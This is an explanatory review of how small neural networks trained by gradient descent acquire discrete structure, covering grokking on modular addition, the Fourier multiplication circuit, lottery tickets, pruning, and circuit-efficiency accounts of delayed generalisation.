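# Discrete algorithmic structure from gradient descent: grokking circuits and the lottery ticket hypothesis

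## Continuous weights, discrete solutions: the question and the basic concepts

Gradient descent is the standard method for training neural networks, the systems behind chatbots and image classifiers. A neural network is a mathematical formula containing many adjustable numbers, called weights. Gradient descent repeatedly changes the weights by small amounts until the formula's outputs match a set of examples. Since the weights are real numbers, training follows a nearly smooth path through a continuous space. Computer programs and wiring diagrams, by contrast, are discrete, because each instruction or wire is either present or absent.

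Researchers have found discrete structure in some trained networks, meaning properties that depend on a choice among separate options rather than on the exact values of the weights. Two cases have been studied most. In the first, small networks trained on addition that wraps around, like hours on a clock, learn a readable trigonometric method that uses a handful of wave frequencies. In the second, some image classifiers contain a winning ticket, a small subset of connections that can learn the task as well as the whole network when trained alone from its original starting values. The question is how training in small steps produces such structure, and how generally it does so.

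*Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes an algorithm as "a fundamentally discrete thing", because each step makes sense only if the other steps are present, whereas gradient descent follows only improvements that begin immediately. The paper's example is the induction circuit, a mechanism in language models that continues repeated text. One of its two parts marks each word with the word before it. The other uses those marks to find an earlier occurrence of the current word, and predicts whatever came next. Neither part lowers the model's error without the other, so gradient descent should not build either, yet language models acquire both.

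Nanda and colleagues consider several explanations, all speculative. Training might move at random until it reaches a half-formed mechanism. Each part might first be useful on its own, as light-sensitive membranes were before there were eyes. Or the random starting network might already contain many faint partial mechanisms, so that training only has to strengthen the useful combinations. They think this last idea explains the most, and call it "lottery tickets" after the work on winning tickets. They also have some evidence that the second explanation is incomplete. In sequences of random symbols with one repeated stretch, knowing the previous symbol is useless without the rest of the mechanism, but their network formed the mechanism anyway.

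Even if gradient descent can reach discrete structure, that structure must have some advantage for training to favor it. *The Discrete Charm of the MLP* (2026) suggests one for a language model whose neurons behave like on/off switches even though their response curve is smooth. The model represents thousands of features with 768 numbers, which makes every signal noisy, and a neuron that is clearly on or off may transmit information more reliably than one in between. The paper calls this "a speculative account, not a proof".

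### Training, weight decay and pruning

Training needs a measure of error, the loss: a single number that is lower when the network's outputs are closer to the right answers. The gradient of the loss gives, for every weight, the rate at which the loss would change if that weight moved slightly. One step of gradient descent moves the weights the opposite way:

θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

Here θ is the full list of weights, L is the loss, ∇L is its gradient, and η is the learning rate, a small positive number such as 0.001. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the gradient from a random batch of examples at each step. Adam, the optimiser used in most of the modular arithmetic experiments below, also rescales the step for each weight.

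Training usually starts with random initialisation, in which the experimenter draws every weight from a probability distribution. Two runs with different draws start with different weights, so the experimenter can test whether they end with the same structure.

Experimenters run gradient descent on some of the available examples, the training data, and hold out the rest as test data (called validation data in some papers). A network has memorised if it does well only on the training data, and generalised if it also does well on the test data. An overparametrised network, which has far more weights than it needs to fit its training examples, can memorise them easily. It can also fit them in many different ways, so the training data alone do not determine which solution it reaches.

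Weight decay is one influence on that outcome. It shrinks every weight a little at each step. Leaving aside Adam's rescaling of the gradient, the update becomes

θ ← (1 − ηλ)θ − η∇L(θ)

where λ sets the strength of the decay. Nanda and colleagues used η = 0.001 and λ = 1. At those settings a weight that receives no push from the gradient loses 0.1% of its size per step, and after 1,000 steps about 37% of it is left. Only weights that keep lowering the loss stay large. The shrinking is itself perfectly smooth, and it never sets a weight exactly to zero.

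Pruning is a discrete operation that deletes some of a network's weights by fixing them at zero. A mask m records the deletions as a list of zeros and ones, one per weight. The pruned network uses the weights m ⊙ θ, where θ is the list of original weights and ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. Ten weights allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 masks, and one mask cannot change gradually into another. Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, cite earlier work showing that pruning can remove more than 90% of a trained network's weights without harming accuracy. Their own contribution concerns what the surviving connections can learn from their starting values. They also make a broader conjecture that ordinary training "seeks out and trains" a well-initialised subset of the weights, but they label it untested, and evidence that winning tickets exist does not establish it.

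A circuit is a part of a network, including its weights, that carries out an identifiable computation. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) define a circuit in their models more precisely as a set of nodes and edges. A node is a single neuron or channel, and an edge is a non-zero weight joining two nodes. One of their circuits uses 12 nodes and 9 edges to close a string in Python code with the same type of quotation mark that opened it.

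### Modular addition and the discovery of grokking

Google's PAIR research group calls modular addition "essentially the fruit fly of grokking". Modular addition is addition that wraps around at a fixed number, the modulus. On a clock face, the modulus is 12, so 11 + 2 = 1. With modulus 97, 90 + 10 = 3, because 100 exceeds 97 by 3. There are only 97 × 97 = 9,409 such sums, so the whole task fits in one table.

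The word comes from *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022). At OpenAI, they trained small transformers, the type of network used in language models, to fill in the blanks in tables like this one. They tried twelve operations, most involving arithmetic modulo 97 and the rest composing permutations of five objects. The standard network had two layers and about 400,000 weights, not counting those that encode the symbols.

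The network received every number as an arbitrary symbol, with no digits or ordering, so any structure it learned had to come from the pattern of the table. For the network, addition modulo 96 and multiplication of non-zero numbers modulo 97 are therefore the same task with the symbols renamed. In some networks trained on modular addition, a two-dimensional plot of the output weights showed the numbers arranged in a circle.

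The best-known result concerns division. Modulo 97, x/y is the number that gives x when multiplied by y, so 1/2 = 49, because 2 × 49 = 98 and 98 wraps around to 1. Power and colleagues trained a network on half of the division table, or 4,656 equations, with more than eighty weights per equation. Training accuracy was close to perfect in under 1,000 steps. Validation accuracy, measured on the other half, barely beat guessing until about 100,000 steps and took close to a million to become nearly perfect. The validation loss rose from about step 100 to about step 100,000, which practitioners normally treat as a sign to stop training. Grokking is this long delay between fitting the training data and reaching near-perfect test accuracy.

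Researchers at OpenAI discovered this delay by accident. Quanta Magazine's *How Do Machines 'Grok' Data?* (2024) reports that a team member went on vacation and forgot to stop the training. MIT Technology Review's *Large language models can do jaw-dropping things. But nobody knows exactly why* (2024) reports that Yuri Burda and Harri Edwards left some experiments running for days instead of hours. The finding is usually dated too late, since MathAI ICLR's *Accepted Papers* lists it in the programme of a 2021 workshop.

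Power and colleagues chose the million-step curve as an extreme example, for emphasis. To produce it, they switched off weight decay and trained for ten times their usual number of steps. Long delays were typical only when the training set was close to the smallest that allowed generalisation; with more data, the training and test curves stayed closer together. The time to generalise rose quickly near this minimum. For one operation on permutations, with 25–30% of the table available, removing a further 1% of the data raised the median time by 40–50%. Weight decay more than halved the number of examples needed compared with most other changes to training. On some operations the network never generalised. For x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, it only memorised the training examples, even with 95% of the table.

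Nanda and colleagues later worked out what such a network computes, using a one-layer transformer trained on addition modulo 113. The main modulus in the original discovery was 97, though some accounts give it as 113. The two groups also used different networks and trained them on different shares of the table, which matters when comparing their figures.

The term grokking describes only when a model generalises, whatever form its solution takes. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, induced grokking on tasks with images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on algorithmic tasks. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found it in linear regression, which fits a weighted sum to data and has no multi-step mechanism to learn. A delayed jump in test accuracy therefore does not prove that a discrete algorithm has formed, and researchers have to examine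 the weights to find out whether one has.

### Three senses of "discrete"

What they may find there comes in three forms, and the literature often uses similar language for all of them.

The discrete Fourier transform rewrites a list of numbers as a sum of sine and cosine waves, each completing a whole number of cycles over the list. A list of 113 numbers, one for each possible input, has 56 distinct frequencies besides the constant. A network's solution can use just a few of these, called its key frequencies. The main network that Nanda and colleagues studied relied on five (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), one of about 3.8 million possible sets of five. A network cannot move gradually from frequency 14 to frequency 15, because a wave of 14.5 cycles does not join up with itself when the list is wrapped into a circle.

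A solution can also use a sparse subset of connections, specified by a mask. This discreteness is exact only because the experimenter sets the other weights to zero. In the dense network from which the mask is derived, those weights are small but generally not zero.

Finally, a solution can be discrete in the sense that it consists of separable operations, such as detecting a quotation mark, classifying it, and copying the result to the end of the string. This sense is closest to what people ordinarily mean by a program, but it is also the hardest to measure, because researchers have to describe what each part does and test whether the description is right.

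Evidence for one of these is not evidence for the others. For example, a cosine wave over 113 inputs consists of a single frequency, yet it is non-zero at every input. Conversely, the Fourier transform of a list with one non-zero entry has equal magnitude at every frequency. A layer of weights can therefore look sparse when described by its frequencies and dense when described by its connections, or the reverse.

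An experiment by Nanda and colleagues suggests that sparsity in individual neurons can conflict with sparsity in frequencies. They replaced weight decay with an ℓ1 penalty, which penalizes the sum of the absolute values of the weights and tends to drive many of them to zero. None of their nine runs grokked. They guess that the penalty favoured sparsity in individual neurons at the expense of sparsity in frequencies, which the trigonometric method needs. They tried only three penalty strengths, so a weaker penalty might have given a different result. However, several networks trained with dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training, reached 100% accuracy with input weights spread over many more frequencies than weight decay leaves.

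Sparse connections do not guarantee readable operations either. In *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks*, Frankle and Bau (2019) pruned an image classifier, ResNet-50, by the winning-ticket method and counted the units that responded to recognisable concepts such as objects and textures. The count held steady until only 16.8% of the weights remained, then fell along with accuracy. Pruning never made the network easier to interpret by this measure. The test is indirect because it does not check how the units combine, but the result does not support the hope that deleting surplus connections will expose an underlying program.

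Gao and colleagues obtained a more favourable result by imposing sparsity throughout training instead of achieving it by pruning. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand is non-zero. Across 20 simple coding tasks, the circuits in their sparse models were roughly 16 times smaller than those in dense models with the same overall loss. So a network with sparse connections can have compact circuits, at least when it is trained under that constraint. However, such models are extremely inefficient to train.

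A network can also have discrete structure that is not visible in its raw weights. In *Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space*, Bebchuk and Shavit (2026) trained small networks to evaluate logical formulas. The matrix of trained weights had no visible pattern, but its product with the matrix that encodes the inputs had clear blocks of positive and negative signs that matched the clauses of the formula. Bebchuk and Shavit knew which product to compute because they had designed the task for that purpose. Nobody has this advantage with an ordinary network, so failing to see discrete structure in its raw weights is weak evidence that there is none.

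Some systems are discrete because their designers made them so. *Weights to Code* (2026) describes a transformer whose soft choices among options become discrete as a temperature setting falls towards zero; the model already performs its task before this process is complete. *Differentiable Exact Learning* (2026) trains a network by gradient descent, extracts a discrete model from it by a fixed rule, and verifies that the model agrees exactly with the target algorithm. These papers show that gradient descent can search for programs when a system is designed for that purpose. The modular-addition network is more surprising, because weight decay penalises only the size of the weights and nothing in its training specifies frequencies.

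## The algorithm a small transformer learns for modular addition

The main network that Nanda and colleagues studied takes three symbols as input: two numbers a and b, each from 0 to 112, and an equals sign. It should output a + b modulo 113. They trained the network on a random 30% (about 3,830) of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums and kept the rest as test data.

In this one-layer transformer, an embedding table turns each symbol into a list of 128 numbers. Four attention heads then combine information about a and b at the position of the equals sign, and each head computes from the inputs how much of a and how much of b to mix in. Each of 512 neurons takes a weighted sum of the resulting numbers and applies ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. A table of output weights converts the 512 neuron outputs into 113 scores called logits, one for each possible answer c. The higher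 an answer's logit, the more probability the network gives it. The network has about 227,000 weights, nearly 60 for every training example.

Training ran for 40,000 steps of AdamW, which combines Adam with weight decay (here λ = 1). The network memorised its training data early and reached nearly 100% test accuracy after around 10,000 steps. By the end, its test loss was 2.4 × 10⁻⁷. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the right answer, so guessing uniformly would give a loss of ln 113, about 4.73.

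### Addition as rotation

The discrete Fourier transform made this network readable. For a list of 113 numbers f(0), …, f(112), the sum of waves is

f(a) = A₀ + Σₖ [Aₖ cos(2πka/113) + Bₖ sin(2πka/113)], for k = 1, …, 56

Multiplying the list by a wave, adding up the products and scaling the sum gives that wave's coefficient: Aₖ = (2/113) Σₐ f(a) cos(2πka/113), and Bₖ is the same with a sine. The 113 coefficients carry the same information as the 113 original numbers, but they make different patterns easy to see.

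The network places each number at an angle on a circle. At frequency k, the number a sits at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113. Adding two numbers then means adding their angles. Increasing a number by 113 adds k full turns and returns to the same point, so the reduction modulo 113 needs no separate step.

The embedding supplies the coordinates of the two points: cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb). Since it is a lookup table with a separate entry for every number, it can hold these values as easily as any others. The attention heads and neurons then combine them into the coordinates of the sum:

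cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

This is the hard step. It multiplies quantities that depend on a by quantities that depend on b, which no weighted sum can do. The last step is easier. For each possible answer c, the output weights compute

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

For a given c, cos(wc) and sin(wc) are constants, so this is only a weighted sum of two numbers. It reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer. The network does all this at several frequencies in parallel and adds the results, with a strength αₖ for each frequency:

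logit(c) ≈ Σₖ αₖ cos(wₖ(a + b − c))

Nanda and colleagues call the procedure Fourier multiplication.

For example, 40 + 90 is 130, which is 17 modulo 113. At frequency 14, each unit is 14/113 of a full turn, or about 44.6°, which puts 40 at 344.07° and 90 at 54.16°. These angles add up to 398.23°, the same direction as 38.23°, which is the angle for 17. The network uses coordinates instead of angles. The coordinates are (0.962, −0.274) for 40 and (0.586, 0.811) for 90. The identities above combine them into (0.786, 0.619), the coordinates of 17.

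### Why several frequencies

One frequency is enough in principle, since its wave peaks only at the right answer, but some wrong answers score almost as high. At frequency 14, the answer 25 scores 0.998 against 1 for the right answer, because eight steps of 44.6° make almost a full turn. Other frequencies have the same problem. Because 113 is prime, the 113 numbers always occupy 113 evenly spaced points on the circle, so the right answer always has two neighbours 3.2° away, each scoring only 0.0015 less.

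But the neighbours change with the frequency. At frequency 35, the answer 25 lies almost opposite 17 and scores −0.990. The table shows the scores when the network's five key frequencies are weighted equally.

| Answer c | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 (right) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 18 | 0.712 | −0.367 | −0.651 | −0.692 | −0.969 | −1.967 |
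| 25 | 0.998 | −0.990 | 0.819 | 0.986 | −0.418 | 1.395 |
| 33 | 0.994 | 0.962 | 0.341 | 0.945 | −0.651 | 2.590 |

The closest wrong answers are now 33 and 1, both at 2.59, so the right answer leads by 2.41 instead of 0.0015. Because probabilities depend exponentially on logits, a single wave of height 50 would make the right answer only 8% more likely than either of its neighbours, while five waves of height 10 make it about 29 billion times as likely as the closest wrong answer. Larger waves need larger weights, which weight decay penalises, so using several frequencies produces a confident answer with a much smaller penalty. The real network does not weight the five frequencies equally, but the differences are modest, with frequency 42 contributing about 1.6 times as much as frequency 35.

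Rangamani (2025), in *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks*, trained a recurrent network, which takes in one symbol at a time and updates an internal state, on the same task and the same share of the data. It learned the same algorithm with six frequencies. Removing any one of them left accuracy at 99.4% or higher. Removing three together lowered it to 87.3%, removing four lowered it to 28.3%, and with only one frequency left it was 6.2%. The remaining wave should still peak at the right answer, but the other answers score so close to it that the network's inaccuracies can easily push one of them higher.

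### Evidence from the weights

A network could add correctly in many ways, so Nanda and colleagues had to show that theirs uses this algorithm. They first examined the embedding, whose Fourier transform has appreciable size at only six of the 56 frequencies. The later layers make significant use of five of those. The same few waves recur in the attention heads, the neurons and the logits. As a function of both a and b, the logits could contain 12,769 wave components, but only 20 are significant, four for each of the five key frequencies.

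Encouraging a sparse Fourier spectrum speeds up training on this task. Dalal, Rathod and Rangamani, in *Sparse Fourier Regularization for Modular Arithmetic Models*, penalised the absolute values of the Fourier coefficients in the embedding and output layers. Their models avoided grokking's long delay and trained up to three times as fast. The ℓ1 penalty that prevented grokking in Nanda and colleagues' runs applied to the weights themselves, not to their Fourier coefficients.

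Periodic weights are only suggestive, though, since a network could use waves in some other way. The output weights give more specific evidence. They form a 113 × 512 table, so the output could depend on as many as 113 independent combinations of the neurons. Nanda and colleagues found that it depends on essentially ten, a cosine and a sine for each key frequency. Rebuilding the table from those ten combinations leaves a residual of under 0.55% of its size.

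The algorithm predicts what each of the ten should contain, so they could check them one at a time. The cosine combination for frequency 14, for instance, came out as

44.6 cos(wa) cos(wb) − 43.6 sin(wa) sin(wb)

The two coefficients are nearly equal in magnitude and opposite in sign, as the identity for cos(w(a + b)) requires. Across the ten combinations, the single predicted term explained between 93.2% and 98.2% of the variance. The formula for the logits, with five fitted strengths, explained 95% of the variance across all 1.4 million logits.

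Most neurons also depend mainly on one frequency. For 433 of the 512, products and squares of sines and cosines at a single key frequency explain more than 85% of the variance in the neuron's output. The output weights are divided by frequency too, so the 44 neurons assigned to frequency 14 contribute only waves of that frequency to the logits. The network therefore performs five nearly separate calculations and adds their results at the end. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, a 2026 paper on simpler networks, describes a cleaner pattern, in which every trained neuron has a single active frequency.

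All these figures measure how well the formulas fit the network, but a good fit does not prove that the network depends on the part the formulas describe. Nanda and colleagues therefore altered the trained network and measured the loss again.

| Change to the trained network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Remove all wave components of the logits except those of the key frequencies | 7.2 × 10⁻⁸ |
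| Replace the logits with the fitted formula | 4.7 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Replace 433 neurons with their one-frequency approximations | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)) terms in the neurons' output | 5.5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Keep only the ten output combinations | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Remove the ten output combinations | 5.27 |

The last two rows show that the ten combinations are enough for a nearly perfect score, and that without them the network does worse than uniform guessing. Four other networks that differed only in their random seed learned different key frequencies, and removing those frequencies also left them worse than chance.

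The table shows that deleting everything but the key frequencies lowers the loss by 70%. This indicates that the deleted parts were not helping on the test data, but the loss was already negligible, so deleting them makes no practical difference to the network's answers.

The formulas simplify the real network. Seventy-nine neurons do not fit the one-frequency description, and the replacement test did not change them. The stricter test, which kept only the terms that the algorithm predicts, lowered the loss, so whatever else the neurons compute seems unnecessary for good performance, as does the 5% of logit variance that the formula does not explain. Nanda and colleagues also ignored a connection that bypasses the neurons. Setting it to zero nearly quadruples the loss, to 9.1 × 10⁻⁷, but does not change accuracy.

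*Nonconformal Distortion and Local Orientation Reversal in the Fourier Circuit* (2026) examines another kind of inexactness. It takes a circuit with the same modulus and five frequencies, treats it as a smooth function, and measures how far its behaviour on artificial inputs between the whole numbers departs from an exact rotation. Such a rotation would preserve angles and orientation everywhere but, as the title indicates, the circuit does not consistently preserve either. The network never receives such inputs in normal use, so these distortions need not reduce its accuracy.

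### How the layers multiply

The attention heads do part of the multiplying. Write x for cos(wa) and y for cos(wb). An ordinary average of the two would be (x + y)/2. In Nanda and colleagues' network, however, the share that a head gives to a is itself a wave, approximately ½ + α(x − y) if one leaves out a similar sine term. The share of b is whatever remains. Mixing x and y in these proportions gives

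½(x + y) + α(x − y)²

and the square contains the product xy. Two of the four heads work this way, one at frequency 35 and the other at frequency 52. The other two have opposite patterns that cancel, and together they simply pass on the embedding at all five frequencies. Nanda and colleagues guess that these two heads make up for an embedding that weight decay keeps small.

The neurons must compute the remaining products, for frequencies 14, 41 and 42. Squaring the input would again make this easy, since (x + y)² contains 2xy. ReLU is only two straight pieces joined at zero, but enough ReLU neurons together can do the same job. In *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, Swaroop (2026) built networks for addition modulo 97 by setting the weights to randomly shifted cosine waves instead of training them. With 128 neurons, the squaring version was right 99.97% of the time and the ReLU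 version 74.8%. With 512 neurons, the ReLU version reached 99.99%.

A network in which the neurons have to do all the multiplying made it clear why having many neurons helps. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) point out that the earlier analysis described the neurons' inputs and outputs without explaining how the neurons turn one into the other. They fixed the attention so that it always mixes a and b equally, and trained the network on addition modulo 59. It had 512 neurons and four key frequencies (12, 18, 21 and 22).

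With equal mixing, a neuron receives the average of two waves, each shifted by an angle φ, the neuron's phase. A standard identity rewrites this average as a product:

½[cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ)] = cos(w(a − b)/2) · cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)

The cosine now contains the sum a + b, but its frequency is only half of what the output requires, so the neurons must double it. ReLU makes this possible by cutting off the lower half of the wave, which leaves a mixture of several waves, including one with twice the original frequency.

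The mixture also contains waves that the network does not need, and the output weights have to cancel them. Yip and colleagues found that a neuron's weight for the answer c follows cos(wc + 2φ). Its output phase, in other words, is almost exactly double its input phase. Leaving aside the factor that depends on a − b, suppose that infinitely many neurons had phases spread evenly around the circle. Their combined output would be an integral over φ from −π to π:

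∫ ReLU[cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)] cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a + b − c))

The right-hand side is the wave that the algorithm requires. The equation can be checked by substituting θ = w(a + b)/2 + φ, which turns the second factor into cos(2θ − w(a + b − c)). Over a full turn, the part containing sin 2θ integrates to zero. This leaves cos(w(a + b − c)) times the integral of ReLU(cos θ) cos 2θ, and that integral is ⅔.

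A real network has a limited number of neurons, so it approximates the integral by adding up the areas of thin rectangles under a curve. Each neuron contributes one rectangle. The neuron's phase determines the rectangle's position and height, and the size of the neuron's weights determines its width. For frequency 12, neighbouring phases were on average 0.054 radians (about 3°) apart. The sum came within 3–5% of the true integral, depending on the frequency.

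As a harder test of their explanation, Yip and colleagues used it to prove an upper bound on the error from the weights alone, without running the network on every pair of inputs. A real understanding of the neurons should make this shortcut possible. The proof guarantees an error of at most 48–70%, again depending on the frequency. A bound below 100% means that the explanation carries some information, but these bounds are far above the actual error of 3–5%. Part of the gap arises because a surplus of rectangles in one place can offset a shortage next to it, and the researchers know no efficient way to calculate how much this reduces the error.

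A plain formula without the factor cos(w(a − b)/2) fitted the network's logits better than one with it (R² of 0.98 against 0.86, where 1 is a perfect fit). This is unexpected, because the factor is the same for every neuron of a given frequency and is close to zero when a and b lie on nearly opposite sides of the circle. The logits should therefore be weak for such pairs, as they are in the "pizza" algorithm, a variant of the method described above.

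The explanation is that most neurons also carry a second, weaker wave at twice their main frequency, which a one-frequency description leaves out. A neuron with main frequency 12, for example, has a weaker wave at frequency 24. In this network, the second wave looks like noise but strengthens the right answer just where the main wave falls short. This is a reason for caution about dismissing the unexplained variance in other networks, although the ablations of Nanda and colleagues give no sign that their network depends on anything similar.

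Integration seems to be common but not universal in networks of this type. Yip and colleagues trained 151 networks from different random seeds. In 100 of them, every neuron had the same main frequency in its input as in its output. Among these 100, the approximation error was below 10% for 82% of the pairs of network and key frequency, but the phases were roughly evenly spaced in only 54 networks.

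Even spacing is not necessary. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that if ReLU neurons have separate random phases for a and b, and each neuron's output phase is the sum of its two input phases, the probability of a correct answer approaches 1 as the number of neurons grows. The proof does not establish whether training finds such weights.

Swaroop's trained networks, which have 256 ReLU neurons and no attention, follow this phase rule almost perfectly. Among the neurons with a clear frequency, the correlation between the output phase and the sum of the input phases was 0.9986. Switching off the remaining neurons changed accuracy by 0.0004 on average. However, the input weights in these networks are close to square waves, which jump between one positive and one negative value. This shape may work better than a smooth wave for ReLU neurons. In the hand-built networks with 128 neurons,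 changing the input weights from cosines to square waves raised accuracy from 74.8% to 79.7%.

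## Why training moves from memorising to the general algorithm

The network that Nanda and colleagues studied fitted its training data thousands of steps before it could do the rest of the table, and its accuracy curves do not show what changed in between. Once the researchers knew which five frequencies the finished network uses, they could use two measures to determine how much of the algorithm was already there at earlier points in training.

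Restricted loss is the loss computed after removing everything from the logits except a constant and the waves in a + b at the five key frequencies. It is low only if the general circuit, the part of the network that computes the rule for all inputs, already works.

Excluded loss is the reverse: the loss on the training data after deleting the key frequencies and keeping everything else. A memorising circuit, which stores only the training answers, should be spread over many frequencies, so deleting the five key ones should raise its loss only slightly. The loss rises much more in a network that relies on the general circuit.

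| Phase | Steps | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | high | high | falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | high | begins to fall | rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | drops suddenly | keeps falling | levels off |

During the 8,000 steps of circuit formation, the training and test losses barely move, but the network's answers on the training data depend more and more on the key frequencies. The sum of the squared weights falls slowly in this phase and then sharply during cleanup. With all but the key frequencies deleted, the network generalises earlier in training than the intact network does. The jump in test accuracy therefore comes after the general circuit has gradually formed, as the network loses its memorised answers.

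The boundaries between the phases are somewhat arbitrary. Restricted loss is still falling after step 9,400, so the circuit continues to improve during cleanup. Networks trained from four other random seeds went through the same phases. All five networks finished memorising at around step 1,400, but the later phases came at different times. Nanda and colleagues have no way of predicting when the jump will happen, and their measures require knowing the final frequencies, which they identified only after training.

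### Circuit efficiency

These measurements show how the network changes, but not why it changes when it already fits its training data. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, propose that the general circuit achieves the same result as the memorising circuit with smaller weights.

A network that gets every training example right can still lower its loss by making its logits larger, but this normally takes larger weights, which weight decay penalises. Varma and colleagues call a circuit efficient if it produces large logits from a small weight norm (the square root of the sum of the squared weights). If two circuits both fit the training data, gradient descent with weight decay will gradually strengthen the more efficient one and weaken the other, because this can reduce the norm while keeping the logits the same.

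On this account, grokking requires the general circuit to be more efficient than the memorising circuit but slower to learn. Varma and colleagues tested these conditions in a simulation that replaces the two circuits with fixed lookup tables. Training adjusts only the tables' strengths, w_G for the general table and w_M for the memorising table. On a training example, both tables add to the right answer's logit, making it w_G + w_M. On a test example, the general table adds w_G to the right answer's logit, while the memorising table adds w_M to a wrong answer's logit.

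Suppose w_G is 9 and w_M is 11. With 113 possible answers, the model assigns a probability of 12% to the right answer on a test question. If the strengths change to 11 and 9, that probability rises to 88%. The logit on training examples is 20 in both cases, so the training loss does not change. A smooth transfer of strength can therefore produce a sudden rise in test accuracy while the training curve stays flat.

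In the simulation, the general table needed half the norm of the memorising table to produce the same logits, but it started with a much weaker learning signal. It began to grow noticeably around step 2,500 and then displaced the memorising table. When Varma and colleagues made the general table less efficient, it never grew. When both tables learned at the same speed, test loss fell at the same time as training loss. The conditions are therefore sufficient in a simple model, but real networks have to build their circuits instead of starting with finished ones.

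Whether weight decay eliminates the weaker circuit or only shrinks it depends on how logits grow with the weights. In a ReLU network with κ layers and no bias terms, multiplying every weight by c multiplies the logits by c^κ. A circuit of strength w therefore needs a norm proportional to w^(1/κ). If the two circuits share no weights, the penalty is proportional to

w_G^(2/κ) P_G² + w_M^(2/κ) P_M²

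where P_G and P_M are the norms that each needs at strength 1. For a fixed total strength, if κ is 2 or more, the penalty is lowest when the efficient circuit has all of it. If κ is below 2, the cheapest choice is a mixture. The simulation used κ = 1.2 and P_M = 2P_G, for which the formula gives a ratio of eight to one. So smooth shrinking can lead to an all-or-nothing outcome, but it does not always do so.

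### Why memorising costs more as data grow

The general circuit already gives the right answer to any new sum, so it does not need to change when training examples are added. A memorising circuit has to store each new answer, which requires larger weights. Varma and colleagues tested this by training networks that contained essentially only one kind of circuit. To force memorisation, they gave the training examples random labels, which leave no rule to learn. For the general circuit, they used large training sets and checked that more than 95% of the logits' size came from the kind of waves the algorithm produces.

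To produce a given logit, the memorising networks needed a larger norm as the training set grew, while the norm of the general networks did not depend on the training set's size. Efficiency varied a lot between random seeds, and the best memorising networks were more efficient than the worst general ones. Varma and colleagues suggest that some sets of key frequencies may be more efficient than others.

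If memorising requires larger weights as the dataset grows and the general rule does not, there should be a critical dataset size at which the two circuits are equally efficient. Weight decay favours the general circuit above that size and the memorising circuit below it. Varma and colleagues derived two predictions from this idea and tested them.

The first, which they call ungrokking, is that a network that has generalised should go back to memorising if it continues training on too few examples. They trained networks on the entire addition table modulo 113, then continued training on random subsets of between 390 and 1,494 sums. The networks already answered all of these sums correctly, but with the smallest subsets, accuracy on the remaining sums fell to nearly zero while training accuracy stayed at 100%. The subset size at which this happened was almost the same for different strengths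 of weight decay. The theory predicts this, because the strength should affect how fast one circuit replaces the other but not which is more efficient. Many of the other tasks they tried showed the same reversal.

Near the critical size, the circuits might also coexist and give the network intermediate test accuracy, which the theory allows but does not require. Varma and colleagues trained 200 networks on between 1,500 and 2,050 sums, and at least six clearly showed this "semi-grokking" when training ended. One levelled off at 83%. Many others paused at intermediate accuracy for millions of steps before generalising fully. In one run with 1,532 sums, or 12% of the table, test accuracy stayed near 55% for ten million steps, then rose to 100% as the weight norm suddenly dropped. Varma and colleagues guess that the network had found a more efficient version of the general circuit.

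Such long runs make it hard to interpret a failure to grok. Networks that Nanda and colleagues trained on 10% or 20% of the same table had not generalised after 40,000 steps, but they might have done so eventually. Their networks for addition modulo 53 generalised with λ = 5 but not with λ = 1. Nanda and colleagues suspect that memorising such a small table takes only small weights, so that only strong decay can favour the general circuit. But on the efficiency account, stronger decay should only speed up the change, so the runs with λ = 1 may have been too short.

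However, the outcome depends on a network's starting point as well as on efficiency, so the critical size is not really a single number. One network trained from random weights on about 2,000 sums reached roughly 70% test accuracy, while networks that started from the general solution ended at the same accuracy with 800–1,000 sums. Varma and colleagues call the critical size "an oversimplified concept".

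### How much depends on weight norm

If weight decay drives the change, stronger decay should make it happen earlier. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) reports ten runs at each of eight weight decay strengths, for arithmetic modulo 97.

| Weight decay λ | Runs that generalised | Average step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 and 0.01 | 0 of 20 | – |
| 0.1 | 10 of 10 | 12,700 |
| 0.3 | 10 of 10 | 4,900 |
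| 0.5 | 10 of 10 | 3,150 |
| 1.0 | 10 of 10 | 2,100 |
| 2.0 | 3 of 10 | 43,667 |
| 5.0 | 0 of 10 | – |

Raising weight decay (λ) from 0.1 to 1.0 made generalisation six times faster. If the same trend holds below 0.1, λ = 0.01 would need around 100,000 steps, so the runs with weak decay may have ended too early. Decay that is too strong prevents generalisation or greatly delays it.

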